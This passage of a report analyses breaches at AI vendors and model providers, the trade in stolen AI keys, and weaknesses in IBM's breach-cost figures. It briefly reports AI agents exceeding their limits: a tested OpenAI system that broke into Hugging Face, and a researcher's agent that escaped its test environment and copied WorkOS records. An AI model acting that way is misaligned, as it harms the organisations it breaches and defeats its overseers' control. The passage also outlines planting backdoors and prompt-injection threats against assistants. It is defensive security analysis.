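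That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. A good backdoor stays hidden until somebody uses the trigger, and a company that found one might not announce it. But attackers have easier options. An attacker can steal a key from a build pipeline in minutes and use it immediately, whereas someone who poisons web pages may wait months for a developer to collect them and can't be sure the attack will work. For now, Calder has more reason to worry about a model file that runs code than about a backdoor in the model's behavior.

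### Mercor: training data stolen rather than altered

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI laboratories, which have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In spring 2026 it confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the March attack on LiteLLM (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

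Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to affected experts in June, says that the LiteLLM malware let an intruder into some of Mercor's systems between March 24 and 30. PyPI removed the poisoned packages within hours of their release on March 24, but the intruder's access lasted far longer. The notice wrongly calls LiteLLM a code scanning tool, perhaps because Mercor confused it with Trivy, the scanner the attackers had used to reach LiteLLM.

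The extortion group Lapsus$ then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. It published samples that seemed to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan reported that it wasn't clear how Lapsus$ had got the data, although security researchers thought TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack, had begun working with Lapsus$.

Accounts of the theft differ in how much they rely on the hackers' claims. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) draws on those claims and on court filings. It lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents, and reports that the breach may have exposed the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. After its investigation, Mercor (2026) acknowledged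 only that a "very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had lost sensitive information. The two accounts are compatible, since 40,000 is less than 1% of five million.

The laboratories had a different worry, because a company that supplies training data learns what its customers want their models to do, how they choose examples and how they grade answers. The Next Web, citing *Wired*, reported that the thieves may have taken such details about several competing laboratories at once. Mercor says the effect on customers' information was very limited because many of them use their own platforms for the work. Only Mercor and its customers can check this claim, and Mercor has shared its detailed findings with those customers privately.

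In its public statements, Mercor describes an intruder who downloaded data but doesn't mention any changes to it. Changes would matter because the fine-tuning experiments suggest that a few hundred altered examples are sometimes enough to plant a backdoor. An intruder who can read a supplier's training data can't necessarily change it, but a laboratory whose supplier was breached would want to compare recent deliveries with a copy made before the break-in.

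Meta paused its work with Mercor, a spokesman confirmed to the *Wall Street Journal* (Bindley, 2026, *USA: AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*). OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. Anthropic declined to comment.

In June, Mercor said that all the frontier laboratories had increased their work with it over the previous few months. But the headline of a July article by Dina (2026), *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, said that Mercor had lost Meta as a customer because of the breach. Both could be true if Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier laboratory, but neither Mercor nor Dina explains the difference. Dina still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers, and Mercor was by then discussing a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation before the breach.

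## What is exposed when the model provider itself is breached?

A breach at a model provider can expose whatever its customers send to its models. In Calder's case, that includes the hotel chain's complaint and order history. The provider may keep copies of all this data, and it also holds much besides conversations.

| What the provider may hold | If an attacker steals it | If an attacker changes it |
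|---|---|---|
| **Prompts and outputs** | Outsiders read what staff asked and what the model answered, including any passwords staff pasted in | Customers act on false answers, such as a wrong bank account number |
| **Uploaded files** | Contracts, customer lists or training examples leave in bulk | The assistant answers from false documents, or learns from altered examples |
| **Account and billing details** | Fraudulent emails and invoices become more convincing | The attacker can add a user or redirect security notices |
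| **Customers' keys** | The thief runs models at the customer's expense and may get into other systems | The attacker can widen a key's permissions or lock the customer out |
| **Published software, and the means of signing it** | A thief can pass off a fake app as the provider's own | Customers install the attacker's code |
| **Model weights** | The thief can rehearse attacks on a private copy | Every customer of that model gets the altered behaviour |

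Calder can check a downloaded package against a published fingerprint, but it can't check a model running on the provider's computers this way because it never receives the model file.

### How long the provider keeps the data

Suppose Calder sends 200 requests a day (an invented figure), and a thief has access to the provider's stored and incoming requests for two days. Then:

requests exposed = requests per day × (days kept + days of access)

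If the provider keeps requests for 30 days, a thief can copy 6,400 of them. If the provider uses zero data retention, discarding each prompt and answer after handling it, the thief can get at most 400, and only by reading them as they arrive.

After the October 2026 breaches at Fireworks, which serves models for Notion and Cursor, the company said its live model service keeps no prompts or answers by default and that it had no evidence of a leak from there (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). The attackers still got billing records and, from a few customers, keys, fragments of datasets and unfinished model weights, none of which zero retention covers.

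The breach of Fireworks AI, a model provider, exposed chat transcripts from Notion. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) explains that the company used Fireworks both to run models inside its product and to sort past chats for Insights, a feature that shows customers how they use AI. The stolen transcripts came from Insights. The sorting jobs probably needed a stored dataset, while the live requests probably left no copy, so a customer that wants to know whether a provider keeps its data has to ask about each feature separately.

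Notion deleted its data from Fireworks on November 4, eleven days after the attackers reached Fireworks' development machines. By then, deletion could only limit further theft. Notion said the breach affected under 1% of workspaces and that most of the transcripts weren't labeled with the writer or company. But people type names into chats, so Notion was right to tell affected customers to treat the contents as exposed and replace any passwords or keys they had pasted in.

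### Four breaches, from the outside in

In November 2025, attackers stole OpenAI customers' data from Mixpanel, an analytics supplier most of those customers had never dealt with. Mixpanel measured how people used the website where developers manage their OpenAI accounts. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025) reports that the attackers got into Mixpanel with a fraudulent text message and exported a dataset.

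OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details, referring websites and account identifiers among the data that may have leaked. It rules out exposure of chats, API requests, passwords, keys and payment details. A setting that deletes prompts would not have protected the leaked data, because it came from visits to a website.

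The main danger was a convincing fake email from "OpenAI" that quoted the recipient's real account number. According to OpenAI, Mixpanel noticed the intruder on November 9 but didn't give OpenAI the affected dataset until November 25. A fraudster could have used the details during those sixteen days, before OpenAI knew whom to warn. OpenAI published its notice the next day and stopped using Mixpanel. The notice mentioned only API users, so in December OpenAI corrected it to add a limited number of ChatGPT users. OpenAI says it had told those ChatGPT users at the same time as everyone else.

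The TanStack attack of May 2026 reached further into OpenAI's systems. Attackers poisoned versions of TanStack, a widely used set of software components, as part of a larger campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware reached two employees' devices and, through them, some of the company's internal code repositories. It copied what OpenAI calls "limited credential material".

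Those repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. Computers check the signature to confirm that an app comes from OpenAI, so a thief with the certificate could make a fake ChatGPT app look genuine. OpenAI doesn't say outright that the thief copied the certificates, but it began replacing them all. It also arranged for new approvals of Mac apps under the old certificate to be blocked, and scheduled that certificate's cancellation for June 12. This gave Mac users a month to update. During that month, a fake app would have run only if the user overrode the computer's warning.

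OpenAI had already been introducing a setting that refuses newly published packages until they reach a minimum age, but the two devices hadn't received it yet. Breaches commonly happen this way, and this one is a reason to be less confident that a leading AI laboratory's computers are all equally well protected.

The campaign also hit Mistral, a French model provider, and in this case the malware went on to customers. Mistral (2026) confirmed that someone had published malicious versions of the packages its customers use to call its models. They were available on npm and PyPI for roughly three hours each, overnight on May 11–12. The npm versions were harmless only because the file they tried to run didn't exist. But the PyPI version ran on Linux machines as soon as a program loaded the package, then searched for credentials.

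Mistral traced the incident to one developer's device and found no effect on its infrastructure, but customers who had installed the package were still exposed because the theft took place on their own computers. GitLab's *Malicious dropper in mistralai 2.4.6 PyPI package* (2026) notes that the upload bypassed Mistral's normal release pipeline, in which PyPI trusts a particular automated job. LiteLLM was adopting the same arrangement. Presumably PyPI still accepted some other credential for the project, which would have left the safer publishing method with little protective effect.

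TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack on LiteLLM, later offered 450 alleged Mistral code repositories for about $25,000, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. The group said the repositories included code for training and delivering models. Mistral said its core systems and user data were unaffected. Both claims could be true, because training code doesn't contain customers' conversations and normally doesn't include the model's weights.

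In July, an intruder got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a model hub where tampering could reach a great many people. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and several service credentials, but no evidence of changes to public models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the intruder was an AI system OpenAI had been testing.

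### What does "no evidence of compromise" establish?

All it establishes is that investigators looked and found nothing. How reassuring that is depends on whether they would have found something if it had been there. Let p be the chance, before the investigation, that an attacker took customer data, and d the chance that the investigation would detect such a theft. Assuming no false alarms, then after a search that finds nothing:

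remaining chance of theft = p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

If p is 10% and the company has good logs, so that d is 90%, the remaining chance is about 1%. With patchy logs and a d of 30%, it is still about 7%, and the company can truthfully publish the same sentence in both cases. (The percentages are only illustrations.)

A customer can get some idea of d from the checks a company describes. OpenAI said it had examined its published software for unauthorised changes and reviewed every approval of a Mac app under the old certificates. That is strong evidence about the apps, because a company can list everything it has published and check each item. OpenAI's statement about customer data is harder to judge because it rests on logs that outsiders can't see, though the company did hire an outside forensics firm, which helps somewhat.

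The breach at WorkOS, which supplies login systems to other software companies, is an example of a low d. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), an outsider first got into one of its internal tools on October 25, 2026. Nobody noticed until October 30, when an employee spotted unusually heavy use of a connected system. By then the outsider had copied records in bulk. For those five days, WorkOS could truthfully have said it had no evidence of a breach.

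The outsider was a security researcher's AI agent that had escaped its test environment. It got in because the tool was open to the internet and accepted a predictable credential meant for developers. It took sales and support records, including summaries of customers' calls, but investigators found no theft of AI keys. An independent firm confirmed that the researcher was the source, but the only evidence that the data was deleted is the researcher's own statement.

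Early statements can also go out of date quickly. On November 2 Notion looked at the data Fireworks had told it about, found only synthetic test data and concluded that no customer data was involved. Six days later it had a fuller dataset containing customers' chats. Fireworks' own first bulletin, on October 9, mentioned access to secrets but no sign of lost account data. Its November update said the first attack had also taken account and billing information, Greig reports. Both early statements may have been honest. A customer that reads "no evidence" in the first week should allow for evidence turning up later.

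### Stolen or altered models

Fireworks is the only company in these cases known to have lost model weights. Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, also lists weights among the affected data. They came from unfinished models belonging to a few customers, a much smaller loss than the theft of a frontier laboratory's flagship model. Still, a company that has trained a model on its own records could lose its investment and, if the model has memorised some of its training examples, expose parts of those records.

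OpenAI reported no evidence that the TanStack attackers had compromised its production systems or intellectual property, and Hugging Face made a similar statement about public models. None of these incidents is known to have changed a model that customers were using. If one had, customers might have noticed only slightly odd answers, much as they would with a model backdoored through poisoned training data.

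The theft of frontier model weights would matter less to Calder than to the provider, because the weights contain no record of Calder's requests. But the thief could test hidden instructions on the stolen copy, with no provider watching for abuse, until it reliably followed one, and then send that instruction to Calder's assistant in an email.

### The market for stolen AI keys

An attacker can get free use of a model without breaching the provider, because customers' keys are also stored at the hosting companies where developers run their applications, usually in environment variables like those stolen from Vercel. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, count nine AI developer platforms, including Fireworks, that disclosed incidents in October 2026, and three more in the first days of November.

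Northflank, a hosting platform, told its customers on October 30 to "assume all environment variables have been decrypted." Users had reported strangers using their AI keys, according to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026). The company's engineers looked at the first security alert within a minute and applied a first fix 19 minutes after it arrived. That is a fast response, but the attack may have started before the alert. KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026) reports that the status page showed a major outage lasting into the night, so customers had to replace their keys during the outage.

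Trigger.dev, which runs background jobs for applications and AI agents, disclosed a breach on November 1. In *Security Disclosure*, Allam (2026), the company's chief technology officer, says an attacker reached the environment variables of some organisations. Some of those variables very likely held AI keys, which customers had good reason to replace, but Allam doesn't mention such keys or confirm that anyone stole or used AI access.

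Read and McCarthy, who work for the security firm Wiz, followed one company's key after a breach at one of its vendors. It is the clearest account of how LLMjacking proceeds:

1. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, someone tested the key with a single request, in a sweep that took a minute and covered several organisations' keys. The request asked for Claude Fable 5.1, failed, and then succeeded with the older Opus 5.5.
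2. For the next few days, the key saw only a trickle of requests. A key stolen from another organisation showed the same pattern about a minute apart, which suggests one program checking that its stock still worked.
3. Four days after the first test, someone tried one request on each of many models from different makers. A few hours later, a script looked up how much the account could use.
4. Heavy use began 22 seconds after that. Over thirty hours the attacker made about 800,000 requests, or seven a second, and roughly 90% succeeded. Spreading them across Amazon's regions avoided most of the limits on speed. It ended when someone dealt with the key.

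The victim's best chance to detect the misuse was during the quiet days in the middle, when there were only a few dozen requests a day. A bill alert set at several times normal spending would have missed them, but a check for requests from an unfamiliar address might have caught the first one.

Stolen AI access is easier to sell than most stolen data, which needs a buyer interested in the particular victim, because a request to a popular model is worth the same whoever pays for it. A broker can collect keys from many victims behind one gateway, sell cheap subscriptions to it and switch to another key when one stops working. The buyer never needs to see a key. The Russian news report *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026) describes hackers selling unlimited AI use for $60 while a victim received a bill of almost $1 million.

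Greig, citing research by Google and Mandiant, reports that some groups now specialise in breaking in and pass the access to others who resell it. The researchers saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations. After the October breach at Railway, another hosting platform, attackers used stolen customer keys to run up $740,000 in charges, according to eSecurity Planet's *Railway Breach Leads to $740,000 in Fraudulent AI Charges* (2026).

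Stolen keys are in demand for more than cheap chat. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, describes a hacking tool on criminal forums that runs on stolen keys, so one theft can help pay for the next. Stolen keys may also be used for distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on an enormous number of answers from a better one. OpenCode, a coding tool, and CommandCode both blamed their breaches on distillation. OpenCode's breach may have exposed the keys of 1.4% of its users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). The companies' explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because a company can detect the theft of a key much more easily than it can find out what the buyer did with the answers.

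### When many customers rely on a few providers

A provider with many customers is a tempting target, but most of these breaches were partial. Fireworks said the first attack affected a limited number of accounts. When a provider keeps its customers' data separate, a breach can expose some customers' data without exposing everyone's, so the provider's total number of customers doesn't reliably indicate how many were affected.

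Security teams worry more about a failure that reaches everyone at once, such as altered software from a major provider or a long outage. Read and McCarthy report that Zeabur, another platform breached in October, is closing because of the breach. Its customers will have to move whether or not the attacker touched their data. A small platform's closure inconveniences a limited group, but if one of the few companies that make the leading models closed, many businesses would be looking for a replacement in the same week.

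Adding a second provider would make Calder less likely to lose service entirely, but it would also give attackers a second place to steal Calder's requests. Suppose two providers each have a 2% chance a year of a breach that both stops the service and exposes stored requests, and that the breaches are independent. The chance that both fail in the same year is 0.04%. But if Calder regularly sends sensitive requests to both, the chance that at least one exposes some of them nearly doubles, to just under 4%. Calder could get most of the benefit without the extra exposure by keeping the second provider ready but sending it nothing until the first one fails.

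Two providers may also be less separate than they look. The stolen key that Read and McCarthy followed was for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from many makers. The attacker could use it to run models from Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and several others. If a company buys all its models through one such account, a single stolen credential or account suspension affects all of them.

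## What does a breach through an AI vendor cost?

Nobody has a reliable figure for the cost of a breach through an AI vendor. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* has the closest, an average of $4.37 million for breaches in which attackers compromised an application, plug-in or API (the interface one program uses to call another) connected to a company's AI. That average is probably based on about 34 organisations, so replacing a few companies in the sample could have changed it by half a million dollars.

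The report still matters because security teams, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), quietly rely on it to justify next year's budget.

### How IBM gets its average

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, does the interviews, and IBM pays for the study, analyses the results and publishes them. For the 2026 edition, Ponemon held 3,558 interviews about breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026). Each edition uses a different set of organisations.

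The interviewees estimate their costs and don't hand over accounts. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) explains that they mark a position on a number line for each type of cost instead of naming an exact amount, then estimate indirect costs separately. There are four categories:

- **Detection and escalation:** investigators, audits, crisis management and reports to the board.
- **Notification:** letters, emails and calls to regulators and the people affected.
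- **Post-breach response:** help desks, credit monitoring, lawyers, discounts and fines.
- **Lost business:** downtime, departing customers and a damaged reputation.

If thieves read the hotel chain's emails through Calder's integrator, Calder's bill for investigators would count as detection and escalation, and any orders the hotel chain cancelled would count as lost business. In 2026 these two categories made up about 63% of the average cost, or $3.18 million by SecureWorld's calculation. Lost business is particularly hard to estimate because Calder would have to guess what the hotel chain would otherwise have bought.

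IBM acknowledges that its sample isn't random, so margins of error don't apply. The researchers think it leans towards companies with more mature security programmes, and they didn't test whether the organisations that declined to take part were different. They also exclude very small and very large breaches. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that breaches in the 2026 sample ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 records.

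Every organisation in the IBM (2026) study had suffered a breach, and "more than 20%" of them reported one that targeted AI models or applications. The study therefore can't be used to estimate how likely Calder is to be breached.

IBM's average also doesn't apply to many of the vendor breaches in the earlier illustration, because they would be too small to qualify for its sample. Multiplying the average by the 60% chance that at least one of Calder's vendors is breached in a year gives an expected loss of about $3 million a year, which is far too high.

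IBM also has a commercial interest in the results. ComplexDiscovery points out that IBM sells the identity, encryption and automation products that the findings favour. IBM's summary of the study, *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), ends with links to some of these products. This interest probably affects which comparisons IBM promotes more than it affects the interviews. For example, IBM describes a $1.93 million gap between heavy users of security AI and non-users as "savings". But a company that can afford those tools may also have more staff and better backups, and the study doesn't separate these effects.

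### What the 2026 edition found

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| **Average cost of a breach** | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
| **Organisations with an incident involving their AI models or applications** | 13% | 21% |
| **Share of those incidents involving compromised apps, APIs or plug-ins** | 30% | 27% |
| **Approximate number of organisations behind that share** | 23 | 34 |
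| **Extra cost associated with a supply-chain breach** | $227,244 | $227,250 |
| **Average time to identify and contain a supply-chain compromise** | 267 days | 258 days |

The organisation counts in the table are calculated from percentages. For 2026, 21% of 602 organisations is about 126, and 27% of those 126 is about 34. IBM's widely quoted finding that 92% of organisations with an AI incident lacked proper access controls is based on the same 126 or so organisations.

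Compromises of apps, APIs and plug-ins involved in AI incidents affected an estimated 4% of the organisations in the 2025 edition and 6% in the 2026 edition. The share of AI incidents involving such compromises fell from 30% to 27%, but AI incidents as a whole became more common. These figures are consistent with a growing problem, but two non-random samples of different companies can't establish a trend.

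The category also doesn't exactly match breaches through an AI vendor. It can include an API that a company built itself and left open, while some attacks through vendors may fall under other headings. IBM reported the cost of malicious models separately, at $4.94 million. A poisoned tool description from an MCP server might count as prompt injection, which averaged $5.89 million. The most expensive type, at $6.07 million, was model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data by querying the model.

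IBM found similar incident rates for open-source and vendor-supplied AI, and concluded that how a company secures its AI matters more than whether it builds or buys it. That may be right, but a breakdown of incidents by source can't prove much on its own. In the 2025 figures, vendors had supplied the AI in 48% of incidents, while open-source models and models trained in-house each accounted for 26%. Comparing their risk would also require knowing how many companies used each.

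### Why the AI figure can be below average

Supply-chain breaches were associated with $227,250 in extra cost, the largest increase among the factors IBM published. Yet breaches involving compromised AI apps, APIs and plug-ins cost $620,000 less than the average breach. Both can be true because the first figure covers suppliers of every kind, not just AI vendors. For illustration, suppose a study included 100 supply-chain breaches with an average cost of $5.22 million, which is IBM's overall average plus the extra $227,250. If 30 of them involved AI apps and averaged $4.37 million, the other 70 would only need to average $5.58 million.

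The group has only about 34 organisations, so chance could also explain the whole $620,000 gap. The average breach cost $11.5 million in the United States and $3.04 million in South Africa. Replacing one average American company in the group with an average South African one would lower the group's average by about $250,000, so three such replacements would more than account for the gap.

AI incidents may also cost less because they end sooner. Breaches that took more than 200 days to identify and contain averaged $5.65 million, compared with $4.32 million for faster ones. According to Cycode's *What the IBM 2026 cost of a data breach report means* (2026), supply-chain compromises averaged 258 days, so a breach of Calder's integrator that began on January 1 would last until mid-September. But Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the stolen Drift tokens within two weeks of the first thefts from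 customers, and Klue's attacker was gone in about a day. IBM hasn't published the figures needed to check whether many AI incidents are short thefts like these, or whether that makes them cheaper.

The surcharge itself is easy to misunderstand. The 2025 edition gives enough detail to measure the cost of a supply-chain problem in three ways:

- Supply-chain breaches were associated with $227,244 more than the average, when IBM looked at that factor alone.
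- Breaches that began with a compromised vendor or supplier averaged $4.91 million, or $470,000 more than the overall average.
- Organisations with a "high level" of supply-chain breach averaged $4.81 million, and those with a low level or none averaged $4.01 million, a difference of $800,000.

Those last two averages combine to the overall $4.44 million only if about 54% of the organisations were in the high group. But only 15% of breaches began with a compromised vendor or supplier. IBM's supply-chain factor must therefore include many organisations whose attackers got in some other way, so Calder shouldn't treat $227,250 as the cost of a vendor breach.

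A company shouldn't add the supply-chain surcharge to the others on IBM's list. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a corrected version of ComplexDiscovery's article, explains that IBM measured each factor in isolation and published only 20 of the 30 it analysed. The four largest published increases, for supply-chain breaches, complex security systems, unapproved software and breaking regulations, total about $838,000. A company with all four problems wouldn't necessarily pay that much extra, because the same expensive breach can contribute to all four figures.

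The supply-chain surcharge changed by only six dollars between the two editions, even though the samples were different and the average breach cost rose by 12%. This could be a coincidence. The surcharge for complex security systems also barely moved, from $207,914 to $208,265, while the one for breaking regulations rose by more than $27,000. IBM has not explained this. The supply-chain figure can also differ by country, and IBM Canada (2026) put it at about CA$367,899. The dollar-level precision of all these figures is misleading. It would be fairer to describe the global result as an average increase of roughly $200,000, with no proof of cause.

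### Two sums that don't add up

IBM wrote in its key findings for 2025 that AI incidents had led to "broad data compromise (60%)" and operational disruption (31%). The 60% figure does not appear in the detailed results, which show that 31% of organisations with an AI incident reported unauthorised access to sensitive data and 29% reported a loss of data integrity, meaning data had been altered or damaged.

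IBM probably added the two figures. But organisations could choose more than one answer, and an intruder who alters data has often read it too, so the sum may count some organisations twice. The share with at least one of these problems could be from 31%, if everyone who reported damaged data also reported unauthorised access, to 60%, if nobody reported both. That is between 24 and 47 of the roughly 78 organisations with AI incidents that year.

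The 60% probably covers AI incidents of every kind, because the 31% for disruption matches the result for all of them. It seems to describe supply-chain attacks in particular because it came straight after a sentence about compromised apps, APIs and plug-ins. ITPro's *AI breaches aren’t just a scare story any more* repeated the 60% as a knock-on effect of these incidents.

The other puzzle is in the 2026 edition. Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic*, reports an average of $5.33 million for incidents involving AI and $4.70 million for those without it. If every breach belongs to one group or the other, the overall average of $4.99 million fixes the size of the AI group:

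share involving AI = (4.99 − 4.70) / (5.33 − 4.70) ≈ 46%

But only 21% of organisations had an incident involving their AI models or applications. At that share, the overall average would be $4.83 million, $160,000 less than IBM reported.

Some organisations may not have known whether AI was involved, as was the case for 8% in 2025. If the share was the same in 2026 and IBM left those organisations out of both groups, their average cost would have to be about $6.7 million to close the gap, which seems too high.

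A likelier explanation is that the $5.33 million group also includes incidents involving shadow AI, which affected 43% of organisations in 2026, up from 20%, and averaged $5.39 million. Adding organisations that had other AI incidents, and allowing for overlap, could easily give a group of about 46%. The $630,000 difference in 2026 would also be surprising if IBM were comparing the same kinds of incident as in 2025, when breaches that targeted a company's own AI averaged $4.46 million, almost exactly the same as breaches in general.

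If this explanation is right, Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs* (2026) wrongly treats $5.33 million as the average for the organisations that had the 92% access-control failure rate.

### How the figures get misquoted

IBM put the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, up from $4.44 million a year earlier. Security Management misreported the new average as $6 million, up from $4.99 million. The $6 million figure is for malicious attacks in which the attacker used AI, for instance to imitate someone's voice. IBM's report page contributes to the confusion by also giving $6 million as the cost of a model inversion attack.

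Attacks that used AI cost an average of $6.04 million, about $1 million more than other malicious attacks. Cycode misreported this as an extra $1 million on "every breach". Claims Journal's *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average* (2026) says AI-driven attacks added the $1 million that brought the average to $4.99 million, but the average rose by only $550,000. Neither the $6.04 million average nor the $1 million difference measures the cost of a breach through an AI vendor, since a criminal can use AI to write a phishing email to a company that has no AI of its own.

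Joos makes a mistake that concerns vendors more directly, writing that attackers got in through a compromised API, connected application or misconfigured cloud service at about one in five affected companies. In the study, about one in five of all organisations had an AI incident. Compromised apps, APIs and plug-ins accounted for 27% of those incidents, and cloud misconfigurations for another 27%.

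Some of IBM's own percentages are wrong or inconsistent. ComplexDiscovery noticed that IBM describes the $6.07 million cost of model inversion as 18% above the global average, when the figures work out to 22%. IBM also gives the rise in American breach costs as 13% in one place and 11% in another. These errors are small, but IBM's percentages are worth recalculating before presenting them to a board.

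### Verizon's larger count

Verizon's yearly study has a much bigger sample, with more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). Third parties were involved in 48% of them. That share was 30% in the previous edition and 15% the year before, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025), so it has more than tripled in two years.

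The security blogger jcmunera (2026) explains that Verizon's broad definition of third-party involvement covers thefts of hosted data, misuse of a vendor's access, and attacks that get in through a product the victim uses. If Calder forgot to update its firewall and an attacker used a known flaw in it, the breach could count as involving a third party, even though nobody had broken into the firewall's maker. Verizon also found that exploited software flaws had overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way in, at 31% of breaches. Some of the rise to 48% may therefore come from flaws in vendors' products rather than breaches at vendors.

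In their 2025 reports, Verizon found third-party involvement in 30% of breaches, while IBM traced 15% to a compromised vendor or supplier. Much of the difference may be because IBM counted only how the attacker first got in. For Calder, Verizon's study is better evidence that vendor problems are common, but only IBM's study measures what they cost.

Some reports also misstate Verizon's figures. Expert Insights put "half of all incidents" in a headline, but the 48% is a share of confirmed breaches and excludes about 9,000 other incidents that Verizon recorded. ThaiCERT's headline attributes 31% of breaches to AI-assisted attacks, but that is the share that began with any exploited flaw, whether or not the attacker used AI. National Law Review (2026) reports that ransomware was also present in 48% of breaches. A single breach can involve both ransomware and a third party, so the two percentages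 can't be added together.

Both studies cover the period of the Drift thefts but end before the attacks on LiteLLM, Klue and Fireworks. Their next editions should be more informative about AI vendors, especially if they count AI vendors separately from other suppliers.

Insurance claims could provide a useful check, because an insurer records what it paid rather than what a manager remembers. But claims leave out losses below the excess (the part the customer pays first), losses the policy doesn't cover, and losses at companies without insurance. The insurer would also have to record that a breach started at an AI vendor. If Calder claimed for a stolen mailbox, its insurer might record only "email compromise".

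### The costs that nobody adds up

IBM's report measures the cost of a breach to one organisation at a time. That suits a company whose own server was attacked, but a breach at a vendor can impose costs on hundreds of customers, and the report doesn't add those costs together.

IBM's 2026 sample misses many of the costs because it includes no breach of fewer than 2,590 records. Searches and key replacements like those Cloudflare and Elastic carried out after the Drift thefts take skilled people's time even when a company finds that it lost very little.

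An invented example shows how much this could matter. A breach at an integrator affects 700 customers. Of these, 650 spend $20,000 each on checking their logs and replacing keys, 45 spend $200,000 each on a fuller investigation, and five have a serious data breach that costs $5 million each:

total = (650 × $20,000) + (45 × $200,000) + (5 × $5 million) = $47 million

In this example, a study that included only the five serious breaches would report an average cost of $5 million and miss $22 million of the total. The average over all 700 customers is about $67,000. Both averages are correct, so a salesperson could quote the first and the integrator the second. Multiplying IBM's $4.99 million by 700 would give about $3.5 billion, more than seventy times the true total.

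IBM's categories also don't clearly cover some costs typical of AI, such as the charges from LLMjacking. If a thief uses Calder's key only to run models, without accessing Calder's records, the event might not meet IBM's definition of a data breach, which requires that confidential or personal data was potentially at risk. A laboratory whose training methods leak through a data supplier may lose part of its lead over competitors, and nobody would know for years what that was worth.

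Costs can also be attributed to the wrong breach. An attacker who copies a key from Calder's support records this year might use it to get into Calder's cloud account next year. Calder's staff would probably record the second incident as a stolen credential and not mention the vendor that lost it.

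## How far are weak access controls to blame?

Among organisations with an AI-related breach, 97% in IBM's 2025 study and 92% in its 2026 study lacked proper AI access controls. These percentages alone can't establish that missing controls caused nearly all of those breaches, because most companies without an AI breach may lack the same controls.

Emerging Europe reports that IBM counts role-based access and multifactor authentication among proper controls. Under role-based access, a person's job determines what they may do, so Calder's warehouse staff couldn't open the assistant's store of customer complaints.

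IBM worded the 2025 finding in two ways. In its summary, IBM wrote that 97% of AI-related breaches involved AI systems without proper controls, while in its detailed results it wrote that 97% of the affected organisations said they lacked such controls. Suppose Calder protected its complaints assistant well but left a trial chatbot open to everyone, and attackers got in through the assistant. Calder might truthfully say it lacked proper controls, although the system the attackers used had them.

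The fall from 97% to 92% is also weak evidence of improvement, because few organisations had proper controls in either year and the two years cover different companies. About 76 of 78 organisations lacked them in 2025 and about 116 of 126 in 2026, so the number with proper controls rose from about two to about ten.

In its 2026 report, quoted by Security Management, IBM nevertheless blames the missing controls for incidents driven by "basic enforcement gaps that don't even require attacker sophistication". But IBM also lists compromised APIs, vulnerable applications and cloud misconfigurations among the root causes, and a company with strict logins can still run a vulnerable application.

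### The comparison IBM left out

To judge whether missing controls matter, a reader needs to know how common they were among organisations without an AI breach. IBM doesn't give that figure, but it does report that only 40% of all 602 organisations in 2026 used access controls on AI models and data. If both questions measured the same thing, subtraction gives the rest:

| | AI-related breach | No reported AI-related breach | All organisations |
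|---|---|---|---|
| **Had access controls** | 10 (8%) | 231 (49%) | 241 (40%) |
| **Lacked access controls** | 116 (92%) | 245 (51%) | 361 (60%) |
| **Total** | 126 | 476 | 602 |

About half (51%) of the organisations that had no AI breach lacked access controls, but the share was much higher, at 92%, among those that had one. Of the organisations without controls, 32% had an AI breach, compared with 4% of those with them.

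That eightfold difference could come entirely from the wording. The 92% is for organisations that lacked *proper* controls, while the 40% is for organisations that used any controls. Suppose the 126 organisations with AI breaches used controls at the same 40% rate as everyone else, so about 50 of them had some. If 40 of those 50 decided after the breach that their controls hadn't been good enough, IBM would get its 92%. This is plausible, because a manager who has just watched an attacker get past a control is unlikely to call it proper.

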